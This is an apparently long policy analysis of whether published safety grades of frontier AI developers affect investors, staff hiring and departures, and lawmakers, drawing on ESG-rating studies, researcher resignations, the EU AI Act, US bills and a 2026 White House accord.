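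Investors also have little chance of forcing a change by voting. Elon Musk owns 42% of SpaceX but controls more than 85% of the votes. Anthropic's founders will keep control through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz. Assessors who want shareholders to act would do better to reach them before a company lists its shares.

### Private talks and coalitions

Investors often prefer to raise concerns with managers privately. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental matters, runs an investor coalition that does this for ethical AI. Mishra reports that the coalition's members managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024, but does not describe any changes companies made as a result of its work.

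The $8.5 trillion is also a poor measure of the coalition's power over any one company. The investors behind Alphabet's Proposal 11 together managed $1.15 trillion, but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Their influence came mostly from persuading other investors, such as the Norwegian fund.

There is better evidence that investors use the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores of internet and telecoms companies. In RDR's *Testimonials*, Michela Gregory of the Canadian fund manager NEI Investments says RDR's expertise helps her make "informed and confident asks of companies". Samuel Jones of the Heartland Initiative, which works with investors on human rights, uses RDR's data to review whole portfolios and find policies that companies lack. Investors may then raise these gaps in talks with a company or in a shareholder proposal. Anita Dorett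 of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights says comparison is useful because an investor can show a company that its competitors do better.

RDR chose these statements to promote its work, so they don't cover investors who tried the data and found it useless. They also describe how investors use the rankings, but not how companies responded. The clearest outcome that RDR claims is Google's decision to drop a plan for targeted advertising after a shareholder proposal, but there are other good explanations for that decision.

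Still, the testimonials show that all three investors found specific gaps a company could close, with a competitor as an example, more useful than an overall score. SaferAI's 65 criteria and FLI's indicators would suit this well. For example, an investor in Meta could ask why it has not published its full whistleblowing policy when Anthropic and OpenAI have.

### Ratings that did move money

Investors have responded strongly to ratings in other fields. In 2016, the research company Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 investment funds on sustainability, from one globe to five. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) found that the lowest rating caused net outflows of more than $12 billion, and the highest caused net inflows of more than $24 billion. Because the ratings were introduced suddenly, the study could separate their effect from that of the funds' earlier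 popularity. Investors paid attention to the globes and largely ignored the more detailed scores behind them. The study found no evidence that the top-rated funds went on to perform better.

FLI's letter grades are at least as simple as Morningstar's globes, but the other conditions mostly don't hold for AI. People choosing a fund often consult Morningstar anyway and can pick from thousands of similar funds, whereas FLI's grades are on its own website and there are only a few frontier developers. Moving money between funds also changes a company only if the fund manager then buys or sells shares and the company cares.

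*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2022) examines what happens after a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating changes. Many funds choose companies partly by such ratings. When a company's rating fell, American ESG funds reduced their holdings and its shares did worse over the long term. When a rating rose, the funds increased their holdings, but the effect on returns was slower and weaker. The companies did not significantly change how much they invested, and they improved their practices only in governance.

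If AI grades worked the same way, investors might persuade a developer to publish a policy or reorganise a board committee, but probably not to delay a model. Even that would first require funds that act on the grades. A fund could write a minimum grade into its rules, but on the July 2026 results, a minimum of C would limit it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

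## Do the assessments affect who is hired and where people choose to work?

A leading AI developer can replace an unhappy investor more easily than an experienced researcher, so its staff could put more pressure on it than most shareholders can. But there is no well-documented case of a researcher taking or leaving a job because of a developer's safety grade, or of a company hiring safety staff because its grade was low. The clearest sign that assessments reach job-seekers at all is a career guide that recommends one of them.

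### Where researchers have been moving

Anthropic has the best grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and also does best at attracting staff. The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

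| Company | FLI grade, July 2026 | Hires for each departure | Share of Google DeepMind's leavers who went there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 22 (2025) | 25% |
| OpenAI | C | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
| Meta | D+ | 3 (2025) | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | C | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | n/a |

The pattern fits the grades only loosely. Meta attracted more of Google DeepMind's leavers than OpenAI did, despite its D+.

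A fast-growing company also gets a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, and Google DeepMind's by 27%. If a tenth of the staff left each company every year, the ratios would be:

Anthropic: (1.52 + 0.10) / 0.10 ≈ 16

Google DeepMind: (0.27 + 0.10) / 0.10 = 3.7

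Growth alone could therefore explain a large part of the gap. Anthropic still had to persuade those people to join, but five current and former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures that were unrelated to safety: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Zeki's researchers added that Google DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have put off people who wanted to do open research.

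An older comparison by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), published that May, measures staff retention. It covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. About eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour.

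Most of these people made their decisions too early for grades to influence them. Someone who joined in mid-2021 reached the two-year mark before the first transparency index came out, and FLI published its first grades only in late 2024. Fortune (2025) instead describes the group as people hired over the last two years, but most of that period also came before FLI's first edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept almost the same share of their staff, even though FLI scored Anthropic much higher in July 2025.

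SignalFire's researchers said they expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and Google DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. If Google DeepMind had five times as many engineers and everyone was equally likely to switch, five people would move to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way.

SignalFire (2026) did not repeat the retention comparison, so it can't show whether retention changed as the grades became better known. It also left Meta's AI staff out of its analysis of AI developers, because LinkedIn does not list them separately from the rest of Meta. The 2025 figure for Meta may therefore include staff who don't work on AI.

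### People who resigned over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

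In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed parts of the departing researcher's account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon left Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, a C+. His complaint is closer to what FLI grades under existential safety, where Anthropic scored lower. A job-seeker who shares his concerns would therefore learn more from the existential safety grades than from the overall ones, but would not find a safe alternative in them, because FLI found the whole industry weak in that domain.

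Other people have left for different reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes two resignations from the same week in February. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry rather than move to a better-graded competitor. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. An earlier wave of people left OpenAI in 2024, mostly researchers working on how to keep very capable future systems safe. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, thought resignations had decimated this group.

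Some safety staff leave AI developers involuntarily. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. CNN (2026) reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and told The Wall Street Journal that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. A count of safety staff who left would include her, even though her dismissal doesn't show how workers choose employers.

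No developer assessment appears among the reasons in these press accounts. This is unsurprising, because these people had worked inside the companies and knew far more about them than FLI's reviewers could. If the grades influence anyone's choice of employer, they are more likely to influence applicants who don't know anyone at the company.

Staff can also worry about safety without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Surveys have measured how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, but there seems to be no published survey or experiment on how much pay they would give up to work for a safer company.

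### Career advice that uses an assessment

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that could help with major world problems. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends AI Lab Watch for comparing developers. It also reports AI Lab Watch's ranking at the time, which put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third, and Meta and Microsoft far behind.

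80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) recommend AI Lab Watch in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, but its rankings probably had little influence on their advice. They give their own reasons for preferring some companies, such as whether they acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them. The guide's longest warnings are about OpenAI, which AI Lab Watch ranked second. They attribute the guide's update to events of the previous year that had made them more concerned, not to a ranking. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, also gave feedback on the guide, which may help explain why it recommends his site. He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so anyone who follows the recommendation now will find an old comparison.

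80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to Anthropic, one of the companies it discusses. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The guide gives the job at least as much weight as the company. It says that work on securing powerful systems is useful even at an irresponsible developer, but advises against jobs in areas such as marketing or fundraising unless the applicant really trusts the company's leaders. By this reasoning, a company's grade should matter a lot to a marketing manager and much less to a security engineer. A low grade could even attract a safety researcher who thinks the company needs more help. Assessors should not assume that bad grades always drive safety-minded people away, or that it would be good if they did. If all of xAI's safety researchers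 moved to Anthropic, for example, xAI would have none left and the total number in the industry would stay the same.

80,000 Hours follows a similar policy on its job board. It says that listing a job means "we endorse the role, not the organisation", and it encourages applicants to research employers themselves. It chooses jobs for their potential to help with an important problem or build useful skills, and its stated criteria do not include a developer's safety grade. Staff normally spend less than a minute on a job if they already know the organisation and the type of job.

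Critics think this policy is too generous to AI companies, because many readers will take a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer, and a job with "safety" in its title may turn out to be mostly product work. Some wanted the job board to drop OpenAI altogether in 2024, after news of its restrictive exit agreements. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on the board but cut its listings to security and direct safety work, because it still wanted capable, safety-minded people in those jobs. The news coverage led to that change, and no assessment seems to have played a part.

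The guide also argues that taking a harmful job can make a difference even if someone else would otherwise do it. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so it loses something if that person declines. For the same reason, a grade could hurt a developer even if it still filled every vacancy.

### Did xAI build a safety team?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and told the company to build a substantial one. This recommendation is specific enough to be a good test of whether a low grade leads a company to hire safety staff. The table shows what happened before and after the advice.

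| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | FLI gives xAI a D |
| September 2025 | xAI fires Devin Kim, an engineer who says he had repeatedly raised safety concerns |
| December 2025 | FLI gives xAI another D |
| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, leaves; Elon Musk reorganises the company |
| July 2026 | FLI gives xAI an F and recommends a substantial safety team |
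| December 2026 | The White House says that xAI's owner, SpaceX, has agreed to form an internal safety team |

xAI's safety work shrank despite two D grades. Fortune (2026) reported that Ba left on friendly terms and that half of the 12 founders had left by then. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that Musk then divided the company into four areas, none of them safety, and told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". One former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI (Futurism's *Safety Last*). In *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee says that the company had let its safety team go and had little safety review left.

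Kim alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

Musk answered the criticism in February by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). A company could manage risk well without a separate safety team if its engineers had clear duties and someone had the power to stop a release. xAI could have described such arrangements in FLI's 2026 survey, but it did not respond.

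The F therefore came after the departures and may be partly a result of them rather than a cause. There is no evidence that xAI hired anyone because of the grade.

The White House agreement is the first sign of change in the direction FLI wanted. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that SpaceX had until 31 December to form the team. Government pressure is a much better explanation for this than xAI's F from FLI. The timing and content match FLI's advice, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to the same thing, even though Anthropic already had the best grade and FLI does not grade Nvidia.

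Changes at other developers don't show an effect either. OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026, two months after FLI gave the company a C+. In July, FLI advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who could halt a release independently of its executives. The next month, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, handed day-to-day control to the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. This put a different executive in charge but did not create the independent check FLI had asked for.

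### Separating a grade from a reputation

Anthropic was attracting people who cared about safety before anyone graded it. Its founders included seven people who left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, two years before the first transparency index. AI researchers often know people at several companies and can ask them how decisions get made. Anthropic has kept its staff without matching Meta's largest pay offers, which suggests they value something besides salary. That could be the company's reputation for safety, but it could equally be their shares, which have risen greatly in value.

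A survey experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would offer engineers a choice between two imaginary jobs with the same salary, shares and type of work, and randomly assign each engineer to one of three groups:

- **Names only:** the engineers see that one job is at Anthropic and the other at Meta.
- **Names and grades:** they also see the C+ and the D+.
- **Grades only:** they see the grades but not the companies' names.

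Suppose 60% of the first group choose Anthropic, and 64% of the second. Anthropic's name then adds 10 percentage points to an even split, and the grade adds another four. The third group would show how much a grade matters when applicants know nothing else, much like a graduate considering an unfamiliar company. A follow-up question could check how much of the 10 points is due to safety, since people may like Anthropic for other reasons.

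The survey would need about 2,300 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. Together, that is more than a fifth of all the people Zeki tracks. Researchers could manage with fewer by asking each person about several pairs of jobs, or could include computer science students.

People may also overstate how much they would care about safety when their own pay is at stake. A job board could study real choices by showing FLI's grades beside its listings to a random half of visitors, then later asking all visitors where they applied and which offers they accepted. 80,000 Hours would be an obvious partner, but its readers think about AI risk far more than most engineers do. Many already have a view of each company, so the grades might influence them less than they would influence visitors to an ordinary job site.

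Testing the effect on companies is harder because there are so few of them. An assessor could at least save every developer's job advertisements before publishing its grades and again six months later, then check whether the companies it had criticised for weak safety teams had increased their advertising for safety jobs more than the others. This would not measure hiring itself, because a company can advertise jobs without filling them.

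## Do lawmakers and regulators use the assessments?

Lawmakers have written rules that cover many of the same topics as the assessments, but there is little evidence that the grades led them to do so. Some of the people behind the assessments have also helped write policy, and they have probably had more influence that way than through the grades.

Officials could use an assessment in four ways. A legislator could cite low scores as evidence that companies disclose too little. A committee's staff could copy an indicator's wording into a bill. A regulator could use the indicators to check whether companies obey an existing law. An agency could investigate a company or refuse it a contract because of a bad grade. Copied wording is the easiest of these uses to confirm, because anyone can compare the texts and their dates.

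### Scoring companies against a government's list

Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked six leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The companies did so on 27 October 2023, and the government released its own list of 42 recommended practices the same day.

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the companies' policies with the government's list of best practices before the summit began. The government had asked for the policies, but the researchers don't mention any request for scores. Their group of 15 included researchers from Cambridge and Oxford, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched AI Lab Watch six months later. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each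 it failed to meet, with a maximum score of 84.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on scaling up safely |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy still unpublished |
| Amazon | 58% | Sharing information about its models |
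| Meta | 48% | Protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

The researchers' summary, that no company met more than 82% of the practices, is slightly too generous. Anthropic could have earned its 82%, or 69 points, by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and possibly meeting the other 15. It therefore clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices.

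Their most urgent recommendation was that the other five companies publish a policy on scaling up safely, later called a safety framework. Seven months later, at the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish such frameworks. The scores deserve little credit for this, because the government's list already called for these policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs before anyone scored them. The scores may have somewhat embarrassed the companies that had no such policy.

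A Stanford group had done something similar that June, one day after the European Parliament voted for its version of the AI Act. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) identified 22 requirements that the draft placed on companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each of the 12 requirements they could judge from public information, for a maximum total of 48. A company that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would have scored 42, so they concluded that developers could feasibly comply.

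Anthropic's results show how much a developer's ranking depends on the list of requirements. Anthropic scored less than 25% on the European requirements in June, placing it in the bottom three, and came first on the British ones in October. The European draft emphasised disclosure about data, computing power and energy, areas where open developers did well. The British list gave more weight to security and to managing dangerous capabilities. Regulators have to decide what they want to measure before a ranking can help them.

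In both cases officials wrote the standard and researchers then measured companies against it, as Wang and colleagues later did with the White House commitments. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the indicators' similarity to the rules is not evidence that the assessors influenced the rules.

### Was the transparency index incorporated into the AI Act?

Wan and colleagues make the stronger claim that policymakers "incorporated" the 2023 edition of the Stanford-led transparency index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into a bill in the US Congress. Judging by the dates, the index could have had some influence on the Act, but there was little time for it.

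| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its version of the Act, including disclosure duties for foundation models |
| 18 October 2023 | The Stanford-led group launches the transparency index |
| 28 November 2023 | The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, circulates a compromise text |
| 1 December 2023 | The Stanford group publishes its own proposed compromise |
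| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the launch date. By then, the Parliament had already asked for much of what the index measures. For instance, it asked for developers to disclose their computing power four months before the index appeared, so that idea cannot have come from the index.

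The index could still have affected the details. The next table compares the last Council text before the deal, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023), with Stanford CRFM's proposal (2023) and the final law, mainly the documentation list in *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act.

| Subject | Council text, 28 November | Stanford proposal, 1 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of all training data, not only copyrighted works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
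| Computing power and training time | Yes, but not public | Yes, public | Yes, but not public |
| Energy use | Only a possible addition to later codes of practice | Yes; if unknown, who runs the hardware and where | Yes; if unknown, an estimate based on computing resources |
| Distribution | "All forms" in which the company puts the model on the market | Distribution channels | "Methods of distribution" |
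| Access for independent auditors | No | Yes, for high-impact models | No |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | No | No | No |

The wording on distribution is the most likely to have been borrowed. The Stanford proposal cites indicator 68 of the index as its source for this item, and the final wording is closer to the proposal than to the Council's text. But the Council had already asked for nearly the same information, so negotiators may just have shortened the Council's sentence.

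The energy rule is a stronger hint that Stanford influenced the Act. Both the Stanford proposal and the Act require developers to report energy use and give those that do not know it another way to comply, while the Council's documentation list did not mention energy. But the Parliament had also wanted energy disclosures, and negotiators could easily have thought of an exception for unknown figures themselves. If the rule did come from Stanford, it came from the proposal rather than the index's scores.

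Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that their proposal and the final law both extend the training data summary beyond copyright. This is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the law, because the Council's text already included the extension three days before they published the proposal. They had been in contact with EU legislators for months, so they may have suggested it earlier in private, but the published documents cannot show whether they did.

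The index and the Act differ most in who gets the information. The index rewards companies for disclosing information to the public. Bommasani and colleagues count 25 requirements in the Act for general-purpose models, and only one, the training data summary, requires companies to publicly disclose information specific to these models. Most of the other information goes to governments or to firms that build on the models. The Act also leaves out the access for outside auditors that the researchers wanted.

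In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues found that the EU AI Act's requirements match 30 of the 100 indicators in their own index. That was the most of the six policies they examined; the American bill matched 20 and the G7's code of conduct 12. None of the six covered data labour, even though the first index had named it as one of the two areas where lawmakers most needed to act. The group also left it out of its own proposal to the EU, probably because it wanted a compromise that all sides could accept.

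Others were also trying to change the text. In September, Microsoft (2023) had sent negotiators amendments asking them to keep the Parliament's term "foundation model" and make developers' duties more feasible. The Stanford group also used that term, but negotiators chose "general-purpose AI model".

The documents show that the researchers took part in the debate and used the index to argue that developers were too secretive. The researchers may also have affected a few details, but "incorporated" is too strong a word for that. A negotiator's notes or a dated e-mail could show that they had more influence.

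### The European code of practice

The transparency group has a clearer connection to the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's lead researchers, was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the transparency chapter. The chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, mainly commits developers to documenting their models as the Act requires, so the drafters were filling in the details of an existing law. Those details matter a lot, because a company can meet a vague duty without giving specific information.

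This influence came through Bommasani's expertise and would be hard to separate from the index. He would probably have been a strong candidate for the role without the index, because he had published widely on foundation models. But building it gave him unusually detailed knowledge of what companies can disclose and what excuses they give when they don't.

SaferAI's influence on the code is harder to trace. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. These steps are similar to the four dimensions of SaferAI's ratings, which first came out nine months before the code and so could have influenced it. But both follow the usual steps of risk management in older industries, so they could be similar even if SaferAI had no influence. Crediting SaferAI with a provision would require a draft showing that the provision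 appeared after SaferAI had proposed it.

### The American transparency bill

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* nine weeks after the index came out. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to set rules on what developers disclose about training data, computing power, evaluations and risks.

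The timing and subject fit the researchers' claim, but the sponsors gave other reasons for the bill. Its findings cite copyright lawsuits and harm from inaccurate or biased answers. The press release, published by the Falls Church News-Press as *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), gives the same reasons. Neither mentions the index. The bill also covered how companies label their training data and check the labels, which sounds similar to the index's section on data labour. But the bill was concerned with the accuracy of the labels rather than the workers and their pay, which the index covers.

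That bill never became law. Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026 with Sara Jacobs and the Republican Mike Lawler. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* drops the item on labelling, exempts fully open-source models and raises one of the thresholds for coverage from 30,000 monthly users to 10 million. It also requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of training data. That phrase was not in the 2023 bill, but the EU's Act uses it for its own public summary, which suggests that the drafters borrowed it from the European law. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists three organisations that endorse the bill, none of them an assessor.

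The index may still have helped convince the sponsors or their staff in 2023 that developers were too secretive. A researcher could easily find out by asking the people who drafted the bill.

### State laws

California's SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that Newsom immediately commissioned expert advice on what to do instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) begins its account of the bill with the veto and the working group that Newsom set up.

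Bommasani, Alexander Wan and Percy Liang were among the experts who wrote the group's report, and all three also worked on the transparency index. They could use what they had learned from the index in the report, even if no one in the state capital had seen its scores.

Developers' existing practices are another likely source of SB 53's wording. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law "codifies" safety practices that several Californian developers had already adopted voluntarily. For example, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading ones were already doing. Assessors had spent two years pointing out which companies lacked a framework, and this may have helped to make frameworks seem normal. But Wiener could also have learned about them from the companies' websites.

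The law's supporters and the graders overlap. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Encode was one of three sponsors of SB 53, which in California means groups that promoted the bill from outside the legislature. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Both the law and FLI's index cover whistleblower protection, which may simply reflect the shared concerns of people in the same circle.

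SB 53 could make assessments more useful to officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that the law forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties. If a company's framework promises outside testing before any internal use of a new model, but its survey answers show that the testing came afterwards, an assessor could send both documents to the attorney general. These would be far more useful in an investigation than the company's letter grade, because the grade doesn't correspond to any legal duty.

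Assessors will not see much of the evidence on serious accidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish only anonymised totals once a year, so assessors can see whether incidents are becoming more common but not which companies had them.

### Laws as material for the grades

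The clearest documented link between the assessments and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the laws in its own assessment. In July 2026, FLI added both laws and SB 53 as background for its reviewers. It had already matched its indicators to the EU's code of practice in an earlier edition.

FLI also gives companies credit for signing the EU's code. In their transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters like usage policies. Signing may have led them to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

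As more of these laws take effect, a rising grade will be weaker evidence of an assessor's influence. If a company publishes a framework because California requires it, its grade should still go up, since readers want to know what the company does, whatever the reason. But FLI could not count the improvement as its own success. FLI could help readers separate the two causes by marking which indicators are legally required for each company. A company that improved only on those indicators was probably responding to the law.

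Assessments that showed at a glance where companies appear to fall short of a legal duty would also help regulators. Outsiders can judge compliance well when the duty is to publish something. They can judge compliance with very little of the EU's AI Act, because companies send most of the required information to officials in private, so the regulator will usually know more than the assessor.

### What the White House accord leaves to outsiders

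On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

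On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord remains nonbinding. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors are meant to apply.

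An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that FLI cannot, such as whether staff follow a safety framework. If the audits are thorough and the companies publish them, assessors could grade companies on the findings instead of guessing from policy documents.

Several jobs would remain even then. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not signed, so four of the nine companies that FLI grades will have no auditor under the accord. Somebody also has to compare the companies that did sign, since six separate audits won't produce a ranking. The auditors need checking too, because the terms they work under will matter as much as their access, as with the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI. FLI already asks companies about their financial ties to outside evaluators, and it could ask the same about the new auditors, including who pays them, who can dismiss them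 and whether they may publish unfavorable findings.

The government's own reviews of new models are another gap. In June, President Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit frontier models voluntarily 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the administration has not published the framework for these reviews and urges it to do so. FLI has no early access to models, so its public assessments cannot replace the government's reviews. It could at least record which companies submit models and whether they delay a release after a review.

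Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. A regulator with these powers would make outside grades less important for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Outsiders would still be useful for judging the regulator, which may come under pressure from the companies or from a president who wants faster development.

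The 2026 transparency bill would help assessors most directly. Developers would have to publish the required information on their websites, and the FTC would collect similar information in one place in a machine-readable format. The Stanford-led group now spends months asking companies for reports that many refuse to write. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies want federal disclosure rules so they can follow one set instead of several from different states. If Congress used the bill to override stricter state laws, assessors could gain information about training data but lose some of the safety information that California requires companies to publish.

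### How the government treated the top-graded company

Officials do not seem to follow the grades. FLI gave Anthropic the best grade in both December 2025 and July 2026, but the company had two serious conflicts with the US government in the first half of 2026.

The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of the Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used an export-control directive and cited national security concerns. Fable 5 succeeded Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and came with added safeguards. "National security" is too broad a reason to show whether officials doubted those safeguards or thought the model too capable to release at all. OpenAI, which had the second-best score in both editions, later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model.

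This looks like the reverse of what one would expect from the grades. The likely explanation is that the companies with the best grades also have some of the most capable models, and the government was worried about what those models could do. Officials have less reason to step in when a company has a D and a weaker model. An official could have agreed with every one of FLI's grades and still have acted against Anthropic first.

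In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. One of FLI's indicators covers the safeguards that a company places on military use, so an assessor might give Anthropic credit for its limits. FLI's panel still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements". The government can offer a developer that wants defence work a much larger reward for dropping such limits than FLI can for keeping them.

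Under the accord, Anthropic, graded C+, and xAI, graded F, signed the same commitments and face the same deadlines. A government that trusted the grades could have asked for xAI's audit first or given Anthropic more time. The government may have had good reasons not to, since equal terms are easier to negotiate and a private group's grades would be a weak legal basis for treating competitors differently.
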